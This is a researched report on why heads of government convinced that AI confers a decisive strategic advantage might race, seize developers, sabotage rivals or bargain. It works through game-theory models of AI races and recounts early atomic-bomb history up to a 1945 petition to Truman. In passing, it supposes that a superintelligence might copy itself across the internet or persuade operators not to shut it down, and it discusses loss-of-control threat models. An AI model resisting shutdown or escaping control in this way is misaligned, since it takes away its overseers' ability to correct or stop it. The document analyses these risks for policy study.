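# Leaders who believe AI will be decisive: why conviction may bring racing, seizure or a two-power bargain instead of caution

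## What leaders might believe and what safety advocates expect

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become capable enough to change the balance of power between states. People who study the subject disagree about what a head of government who believed this would do. Safety advocates (researchers, campaigners and officials who urge caution because they fear catastrophe from advanced AI) tend to expect restraint. In their view, leaders are complacent because they doubt the technology will matter much, so the task is to convince them. But a convinced leader could also race to get the technology first, take over the companies that make it, sabotage a foreign programme, or strike a bargain with one other power at everyone else's expense.

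### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs.

Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short. Levin and Maas (2020) explain why in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*. A machine that matched people in understanding would still have the speed and memory of a computer, so a program that could read English at a high-school level could also memorise Wikipedia. AI that could do AI research might also design its successor, which would then design a better one. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding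 agents may already show an early stage of it. They also report sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change anything.

Transformative AI is a looser term, meaning AI that changes economies and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a change might not favour the country that started it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread gradually through the world's economies, other states could probably keep up militarily by adopting it themselves.

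Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. It interests governments because it is the physical part of the business. Officials can license chips or requisition a data centre, and an enemy can bomb one. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States.

Most of the argument depends on a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to give its holder "complete world domination". Mateusz, who quotes the definition in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people who favour racing seldom use Bostrom's phrase. They write of "robust military superiority" or of a decisive economic and military advantage,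 and mean much the same. The standard also changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would confer such a lead only if it brought a very sudden leap in military power, since a slow improvement would give rivals time to build their own systems or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear states from attacking one another. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might do so by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating a missile defence that lets nothing through.

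There are good reasons to doubt that AI would bring a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far stronger than its opponents. *Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. But these objections have much less bearing on what a leader who believed in the advantage would do, since a mistaken belief can start a race or a war as readily as a correct one.

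Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require AI that can undermine human control, tends to use that capability harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Current systems show early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not at levels that could cause loss of control, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

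### What advocates expect, and the two beliefs inside it

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has the plainest statement of the expectation. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* begins, "Not if they understand the threat." Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including the people who ordered it. They reason that leaders sometimes gamble with war but do not pursue their own destruction, and that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them on its enemies.

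Campaigners have built strategies on this expectation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, said in its 2024 communications strategy that it wants to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, calls awareness of extinction risk the necessary first step toward any international agreement, and reports that the campaign group ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians backed the group's statement about extinction risk, which early advisers had thought nobody would sign. But backbench legislators and members of the House of Lords control neither an army nor an AI programme. Caution is the only response available to them, so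 their reaction is weak evidence of how a president would respond.

A leader who is convinced about AI may believe that it will give its first owner a decisive advantage, or fear that building it may end in loss of control. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls these the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine. It finds that people in both camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers can keep it under control. The paper also describes a replacement doctrine, whose holders expect AI to take over much human work without upending geopolitics or ending civilisation.

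A demonstration of what AI can do therefore supports belief in a decisive advantage more or less directly, but it supports the fear of losing control only with a further, contested argument. Prominent people disagree so widely about the odds of human extinction from AI that a leader could find a respectable adviser for almost any estimate. Amadori and colleagues list estimates of zero from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (a figure that includes deliberate misuse), 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, and more than 95 per cent from Yudkowsky.

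The two beliefs can occur in any combination.

| Believes AI gives its first owner a decisive advantage | Fears loss of control | Conduct this makes likely |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ordinary commercial competition, with AI as one industry among others |
| Yes | No | Racing, or another move to get or share the advantage; restraint looks like surrender |
| No | Yes | Safety rules at home and support for limits abroad, with little fear of a rival's lead |
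| Yes | Yes | Unsettled: restraint if ruin looks near certain and rivals will stop too, racing if a rival's victory looks worse than the risk |

Advocates want to persuade the complacent leader, who holds neither belief. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underrate the danger of AI that escapes control, but will also be less inclined to start a war over superintelligence. Persuading them to take it seriously could correct that error but also make war more likely.

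Mateusz thinks it is coherent to fear AI without believing it would give any country an advantage, because AI might be able to wreck civilisation and still be useless for reliably imposing one country's will on another. This may sound odd, since a system able to overpower humanity would seem to be a weapon too.

Katzke and Futerman argue that it is inconsistent to believe AI will bring a decisive advantage without also fearing loss of control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its maker if it escaped control. The sudden growth in ability that would produce a decisive lead would also make control hardest to keep, and racing leaves less time to learn how to keep it. However, they take no position on how probable loss of control is, so a leader who trusts the engineers can accept their argument that failure would be ruinous, judge it unlikely, and race.

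Leaders who hold both beliefs are the hard case, and they are not rare. Amodei, who gave the 10 to 25 per cent estimate, has also called for democracies to use AI to win military superiority. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Formal models such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) give the same result when two states are nearly level. Even Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a state might be reckless enough to gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great power against a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are badly wrong. So their expectation of caution depends on leaders accepting something close to their own estimate of the danger,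 not just taking AI seriously.

### What a convinced leader can do

A leader who believes AI will bring a decisive advantage has several options. One is racing, which means speeding up AI development mainly to get there before a rival, with some loss of safety. To estimate what this might cost, Levin and Maas looked at the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme. At their peaks, each took about 0.4 per cent of American output, equal to some $80 billion a year in 2020. More money speeds up the work only once scientists have divided a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its output on nuclear physics and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Levin and Maas conclude that a government's incentives could change suddenly when its advisers report that AGI has become an engineering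 problem. States might then abandon agreements that were easy to support while AGI looked remote.

A state that races may also take over companies and compute, because private firms hold most of the talent and machines. It need not use force, since Levin and Maas note that a state could support private developers in secret and leave the work spread across many sites. There is also a domestic motive for taking control. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority, and a head of state might reasonably prefer that nobody else have that power.

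A state could attack or sabotage its rival's programme to stop it. Katzke and Futerman point out that it would have to act before the rival finished, because if it could still deter the rival afterwards, the rival's advantage would not be decisive. They imagine cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would raise the danger.

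The remaining two courses are agreements. In a two-power division, two leading states share control of the technology and keep others out. Restraint by all would bind the leading states as well. An essay that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July recommends a deal among all major powers, including a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. It also recommends that AI companies be open about nearly everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Both kinds of agreement would probably begin with talks between the same two governments, and outsiders might not be able to tell at first which one they were negotiating.

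A policy of restraint can still involve violence. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries that sign a ban on superintelligence to use military force, as a last resort, against a state that insists on building it. Leaders who fear losing control of AI could therefore order the same air strikes as leaders who fear a rival's victory.

### Why superweapons are the usual comparison

The case for racing depends on AI being like the atomic bomb, a single invention that shifts the balance of power at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to spread that case, thought superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose racing, also use nuclear history. They argue that eight decades without a large nuclear war, and the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, show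 that states can police a dangerous technology. Hendrycks and co-authors compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, in a line that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces. The nuclear comparison has the advantage that heads of government debated nuclear weapons at length, sometimes before the weapons existed, and left records.

The comparison with the bomb is weak in several places. The bomb was a government product with one use, whereas companies sell AI to the public, so a leader cannot halt or seize it without disturbing the wider economy, and a rival can present its programme as ordinary business. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists, argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly for similar reasons, and suggests an "AI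 cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to stand apart from civilian AI, which would make a ban easier to verify. The coding agents that Rendall and colleagues describe are evidence against this, since they are sold to ordinary customers and already help to build the next generation of AI.

AI is also harder to measure than missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. Tests of its abilities are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. Rendall and colleagues conclude that two states might each expect to win a war, or each suspect that the other had secretly pulled ahead. Counting chips helps only until better algorithms let developers do the same work on common hardware.

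The last and most serious weakness is that advanced AI, unlike a bomb, will probably have aims of its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as a reason why using AI to dominate the world may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. A superintelligence that wanted to survive could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators not to switch it off, so the state that built it might not be able to control it.

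### Choosing the cases

Nuclear history can therefore show how leaders behave when they believe in a decisive advantage, but it offers much less evidence of how they behave when they fear the weapon itself will turn on them. In a useful case, a leader came to believe that a new technology would decide a contest between states, and then had a choice. The atomic and hydrogen bombs qualify, as do debates over preventive war and over weapons such as missile defences that leaders trusted while experts doubted them. War games and the conduct of the American and Chinese governments in 2025 and 2026 concern AI directly, but players in a game do not live with the results, and the governments' decisions are still unfolding. It is also unclear whether President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" expresses a belief in anything as strong as Bostrom's concept.

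Studying only races would predetermine the answer, so cases in which a leader held back matter just as much. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and later shared information with Moscow about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such a case counts against the pessimists only if the leader believed at the time that the weapon was powerful. If a leader held back because the weapon seemed useless or the country could not afford it, the case is not evidence about the effects of conviction.

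## How belief in a decisive advantage changes a leader's choice

Whether a leader who believes in a decisive advantage will race also depends on how likely they think racing is to end in catastrophe and what they expect the rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows how these judgements combine. Its models are crude and most of their numbers are invented, so they are useful mainly for showing which changes in belief would change the leader's best choice.

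### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone and succeeds, it gains A and the other loses A. If both race and nothing goes wrong, they tie and each scores 0. But racing may cause a catastrophe in which each state loses L, whoever was responsible. The probability of catastrophe is c1 if one state races and c2 if both do.

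A leader whose rival holds back can expect (1 − c1)A − c1L from racing and 0 from holding back. Racing therefore has the higher expected value when c1 < A/(A + L).

If the rival is racing, a leader who also races has an expected payoff of −c2L. A leader who holds back has an expected payoff of −(1 − c1)A − c1L, because the rival's programme will either succeed and let the rival dominate, or fail and ruin both countries. Racing is better when (c2 − c1)L < (1 − c1)A, meaning that the expected harm from the extra danger a second racer adds is smaller than the expected harm from being dominated.

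In this example, L is fixed at 100 and A depends on what the leader believes about AI. A leader who expects a useful but limited lead might put A at 10. If the rival holds back, they will race only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. A leader who expects a decisive advantage might put A at 50, and will then accept a risk of up to 50/150, or 33 per cent. The second leader tolerates more than three times the risk, even though the technology is no safer.

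The expected scores when c1 is 10 per cent and c2 is 15 per cent are:

| The leader's state | The rival | Formula | Score if A = 10 | Score if A = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | (1 − c1)A − c1L | −1 | 35 |
| Holds back | Races | −(1 − c1)A − c1L | −19 | −55 |
| Races | Races | −c2L | −15 | −15 |

With A at 10, a leader does better to hold back if the rival holds back (0 against −1) and to race if the rival races (−15 against −19). This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. With A at 50, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both leaders race and score −15, though they would have scored 0 if both had held back. The danger is the same in both columns, and only the leaders' estimate of the prize differs. At these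 risks, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when A passes about 11, so a modest change of opinion can be enough to change the game.

The trust dilemma is the more hopeful of the two games, but holding back still requires a lot of trust. When A is 10, racing becomes the better choice if the leader sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is racing.

The choice also depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds. If A is 10 and c1 is 10 per cent, matching a racing rival spares the leader an expected loss of 9, so the leader should hold back, even while the rival races, once c2 exceeds c1 by more than 9 points. At a c2 of 20 per cent, for instance, joining the race scores −20 and staying out scores −19. If the two programmes were independent gambles, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the combined risk would be 19 per cent and the leader would be indifferent.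 With A at 50, the second racer would have to add more than 45 points of risk before holding back became the better choice, which is hard to imagine.

If a leader considers domination by a rival as bad as the catastrophe itself (A = L), the condition for racing against a rival who races simplifies to c2 < 1, so the leader will race too unless catastrophe is certain.

### Rivals who can see each other's progress

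A government that races can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some ceiling, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and failure is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

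Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to measure how much a team minds losing. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A leader who expects a rival to use AI for world domination is close to enmity 1, so belief in a decisive advantage enters the model as high enmity.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. For two teams at enmity 1 with a skill ceiling of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own skill. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

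Suppose the stronger team is ahead by 0.3 and both teams know it. If the stronger team took full precautions, the weaker one could win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.7. So the stronger team cuts its precautions, and the weaker team cuts again. The cuts stop only when the stronger team's safety level reaches 0.3, because the weaker team would then have to go below zero to get ahead. The stronger team still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know where it stands has much less reason to cut, because it can't tell whether cutting would change the result, and it would be adding risk in cases where it was going to win anyway.

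Risk also depends on enmity and the number of teams. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the two risks to 19 and 23 per cent. Increasing the number of teams from two to five, with enmity at 1 and no information, raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent.

*Racing to the Precipice* challenges the hope that openness will calm a race to build AI. States need to inspect each other to trust an agreement, but inspections also reveal how close the contest is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In their model, however, competitors cannot agree to stop, so somebody always builds the AI, with more or less care.

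*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds the option of a pause and reaches the related conclusion that states are less willing to pause when racing wins more reliably. A state either pauses, at no risk, or races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Its choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. The paper's formulas imply that when two states are level, the winner takes everything and luck plays little part, each will pause alongside the other once it thinks catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. To pause while the other races, a state must think catastrophe nearly 9 times as bad. If luck plays twice as large a part, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners brings victory less reliably.

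The paper interprets this element of luck as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. That is generous, because formally the luck is just noise in the contest. If the interpretation is right, a leader who becomes convinced that the technology will work loses a reason for restraint, regardless of how decisive they expect it to be.

### The case that both sides would rather hold back

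Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept the premises of people who want to race, which are that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They follow defensive realism, a school of thought in which states seek security rather than conquest.

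On these premises, they argue, a racing state faces three dangers. The rival may go to war to stop the project, or the AI may escape control. Even if neither happens, the few people who run the system will have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, an overwhelming advantage that could end the democracy the state was trying to defend.

A race to superintelligence carries a risk of war that is hard to avoid. A rival that did not realise what superintelligence could do would not attack over it, but then there would be no reason to race against that rival. The project could be kept secret, but its data centres and power consumption would probably reveal it. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety.

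Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with a score of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to be racing. In the game above, with A at 10, the threshold was 20 per cent. With a threshold of 89 per cent, arms inspectors could miss some cheating and still be good enough. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that verification need not be perfect when both states gain so much from restraint. With a threshold of 20 per cent, verification would have to be very good.

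The argument is wrong to treat a "non-negligible" chance of disaster as enough to make both states prefer restraint. A 10 per cent risk is not negligible, but it still produces a prisoner's dilemma when A is 50. The result depends on how the danger compares with the prize, and the argument leaves out any estimate of the danger.

One of the paper's own examples shows how a state might race anyway. In this example, the United States is 90 per cent confident that it could control a superintelligence. It believes that if it does not build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. It therefore accepts a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. If the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell below 10 per cent, the same government would stop, but only because a defensive realist gets nothing from victory except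 safety. A leader who also wanted to dominate or reshape the world would keep going, and a rival would have no good way to tell which kind of leader it faced.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that either game can arise. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first receives F, and the other receives a smaller amount, S, from adopting the technology later. Each country either proceeds at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose K when AGI arrives.

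Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it is worth (0.5 − x)(F − S). If this is more than K, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

For example, if F is 100, S is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating is worth 24, and a loss of 27 from doing so is enough to make restraint stable. Leaders who believe in a decisive advantage believe, among other things, that second place is worth nothing. For them S falls to 0, accelerating is worth 30, and the same loss is no longer enough.

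Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, countries earn ordinary returns from AI, and restraint can last if those returns are higher at the normal pace. If accelerating would bring a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives but reduce ordinary returns by 1 in each round before that, restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI in any round is below about 9 per cent. So a leader who becomes convinced that AGI is close has a further reason to race, even if their view of its power hasn't changed.

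### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In both of these models, a large enough catastrophe makes restraint possible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't make restraint possible once a race is under way.

Tan's model concerns the end of a race, when a state must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let its rival go first. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system does what its makers intend, and the state that deployed it wins a prize V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise global ruin follows and both states lose D. The state that goes first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the state that follows can expect −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from ruin, so the difference between them is πV − I. Going first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

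Suppose the system has a 90 per cent chance of working, the prize is worth 5, ruin is a loss of 100 and deployment a loss of 1. Deploying has an expected value of −6.5, and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −10. So the state deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 12.2, but it is better than letting the rival go first if the prize is worth more than about 1.1. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If ruin is a loss of 200 instead of 100, the top of this range rises to 23.3 and the bottom stays the same, so a worse catastrophe makes more of these races irrational without preventing any of them.

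Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike normally survives, so all the harm a nuclear war would do is a reason not to strike, but a state that decides against deploying AGI is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would slow a race. Leaders would come to see ruin as worse or more likely than they had thought, but coming second would look no better to them.

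Fear of catastrophe can also lead a leader to deploy sooner. Suppose a leader thinks the state's own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 80 per cent. Going first then also reduces the risk to everyone, a benefit worth D, the harm from a catastrophe, times the difference, or 10 if D is 100. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In this example the leader would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a worse catastrophe would be a stronger reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. All three run companies, but a president could reason the same way.

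The model's weakness is that it compares deploying only with the rival deploying immediately, with an equally dangerous system. The risk of ruin cancels out only because of this assumption. If neither state deployed, each would score 0, much better than −6.5, and two leaders who expected each other to wait would wait. Tan deliberately leaves this case out, treating the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has started. The decision rule also gives no value to waiting for safety to improve, although it improves with time in Tan's set-up.

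Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If the loser were guaranteed half the prize, even the largest prize would not make going first worthwhile for its own sake. A bargain between two leading powers would rely on the same logic. Alternatively, a regulator could require a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin to remove the problem entirely, and admits that no company or state could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still reduce the problem.

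### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much danger a second racer adds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) shows this with a game in which each of two players can start a process where AI systems design their own successors. Starting one gives that player a benefit of 1 and imposes an expected harm r on both players. If two processes do twice the harm of one, the answer depends only on r. When r is 0.25, both players start and both are better off. When r is 0.75, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 1.5, each should refrain whatever the other does. But if such processes either always end in ruin or never do, a second one adds no danger, and an r of 1.5 produces a trust dilemma.

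Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles. Neither would light one if the other didn't, but if one is burning candles, the other may as well enjoy some. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this absurd position gradually, by getting used to small candles before large ones went on sale.

Abraham and colleagues assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one, and so does Tan. A state in either model therefore has no reason to hold back against a racing rival. In the two-state game, this assumption means setting c2 equal to c1, which removes L from the condition for racing against a racer, just as ruin cancels in Tan's equations. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if a second racer added to the risk.

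Which assumption is right depends on where the danger comes from. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it is equally dangerous whoever builds it first, and a second racer adds little risk. If the danger comes from accidents, theft or misuse, two hurried programmes create roughly twice as many chances for something to go wrong. Conitzer suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

This is uncomfortable for advocates who think that any superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In their view, c1 and c2 are both close to 1. Suppose both are 95 per cent and A is 50. A leader who accepts these figures will hold back if the rival does. But if the rival races, holding back scores −97.5 and racing scores −95, so even a leader who is nearly certain of doom has a slight reason to race. The game leaves out the option of trying to stop the rival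 by force, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep.

The models also assign different values to winning. *Against Racing to AGI* begins with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that a race would be far more dangerous than its supporters admit, so they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then argue that even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, so they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing stops being the dominant choice only after this second change.

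This sequence makes racing look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the risks that even a lone racer runs. Still, it suggests that warnings about how badly a race could end may not sway a leader who remains sure that winning would bring a decisive advantage, though doubts about that advantage might do more.

Finally, the models differ in whether leaders have already committed. Katzke and Futerman, like Abraham and colleagues, model leaders who have yet to choose, whereas Tan's leaders are already committed. In 2025 *Against Racing to AGI* argued that no race between states had begun, since governments were investing relatively little at the frontier, researchers still moved between countries and anyone could download many leading models. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but it denies that any rival is certain to. It also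 argues that a state that starts racing may persuade its rival that racing is necessary. If so, a leader who acts too early on Tan's assumption could cause a rival to commit to racing.

### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a state as a single person with one set of preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists this among its limitations, noting that an American president faces an election every four years and that the governing party is also trying to stay in power. This would tend to favour racing, because an opponent can accuse a president of losing to China before the next election, while a president can hardly claim credit for preventing a catastrophe. But domestic politics could also push towards restraint. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop it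 until it was demonstrably safe. That figure doesn't measure how strongly they felt about it compared with jobs or prices.

The models also leave out wishful thinking. They take the risk of catastrophe as given, and most assume that both sides agree about it. Abraham and colleagues say that differing perceptions would change their results but do not model them. Tan lets each leader think the rival more dangerous, but assumes that belief from the start and does not connect it to how much the leader wants to win. In practice, a leader who believes a project will bring world supremacy may find it hard to judge its dangers coolly, especially when the advisers who report on safety are the people building it. With A at 50, a leader should refuse to race alone at a risk of 40 per cent, but one who has talked the figure down to 30 will go ahead. Belief in a decisive advantage makes winning seem more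 valuable, and it would encourage racing further if it also lowered the leader's estimate of the danger.

The last omission is the leader's personal stake, which may differ from the country's. Even a small difference could matter. If A is 10 for the country but each leader personally values victory at 12, a trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power among the drawbacks of winning, but an ambitious head of state might see it as a benefit. Much would depend on who would control the system. Katzke and Futerman mention a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. A president who expected someone else to control the system, and could not take over the project, would have good reason to slow it down.

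## The atomic bomb, 1939–1946

Game theorists usually take a leader's beliefs as given, but the early history of the atomic bomb shows how leaders formed theirs. Between 1939 and 1946, Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill, Joseph Stalin and Harry Truman each had to decide how seriously to take a weapon that did not exist for most of that period. Their actions depended at least as much on whom they feared as on how dangerous they thought the weapon was.

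### Scientists persuade Roosevelt

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt that he had written with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States and feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The letter, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* prints in full, is cautious. Einstein thought scientists would almost certainly soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom sets off others. He considered a bomb "much less certain". One carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

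Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for university laboratories, partly from private donors. He did not ask for a programme to build a bomb. His closing paragraph gave the reasons for urgency. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official had a post at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

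Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, took the letter to him on 11 October. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about money that day, but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning because of the risk that Hitler alone would have such a bomb. So he saw it as a race from the start, though at first he moved very slowly. He set up a committee, whose first expenditure, in February 1940, was $6,000. Enrico Fermi, who led the chain-reaction experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Private foundations paid for most of the work through 1940.

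Work on the bomb sped up once scientists could describe a specific weapon. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD committee, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make an enormous explosion. It thought existing aircraft could carry the bomb, which might be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt that October. Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but to come back for permission before starting production. By March 1942 the United States was at war, Bush thought a bomb possible in 1944, and Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence". Levin and Maas expect governments to speed up work on AGI in the same way.

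The race was largely one-sided. Gosling finds that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission investigated in 1944. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger". Roosevelt had raced in good faith and had no way of finding out how little Germany was competing. However, his decision reveals little about what a convinced leader does in peacetime, because by 1942 nobody could have offered Hitler an agreement under which both sides held back.

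The scientists who raised the alarm soon lost their influence over policy. In June 1940 Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee on uranium, which ruled out Szilard. The next month, according to a chronology in The Spokesman-Review, the FBI refused Einstein a security clearance because of his pacifism and left-leaning politics. From late 1941 a group of five decided policy: Bush, the chemist James Conant, the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff.

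Szilard, still chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, saw the bomb as a defence against Germany, which surrendered in May 1945. That spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to Truman. In July he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

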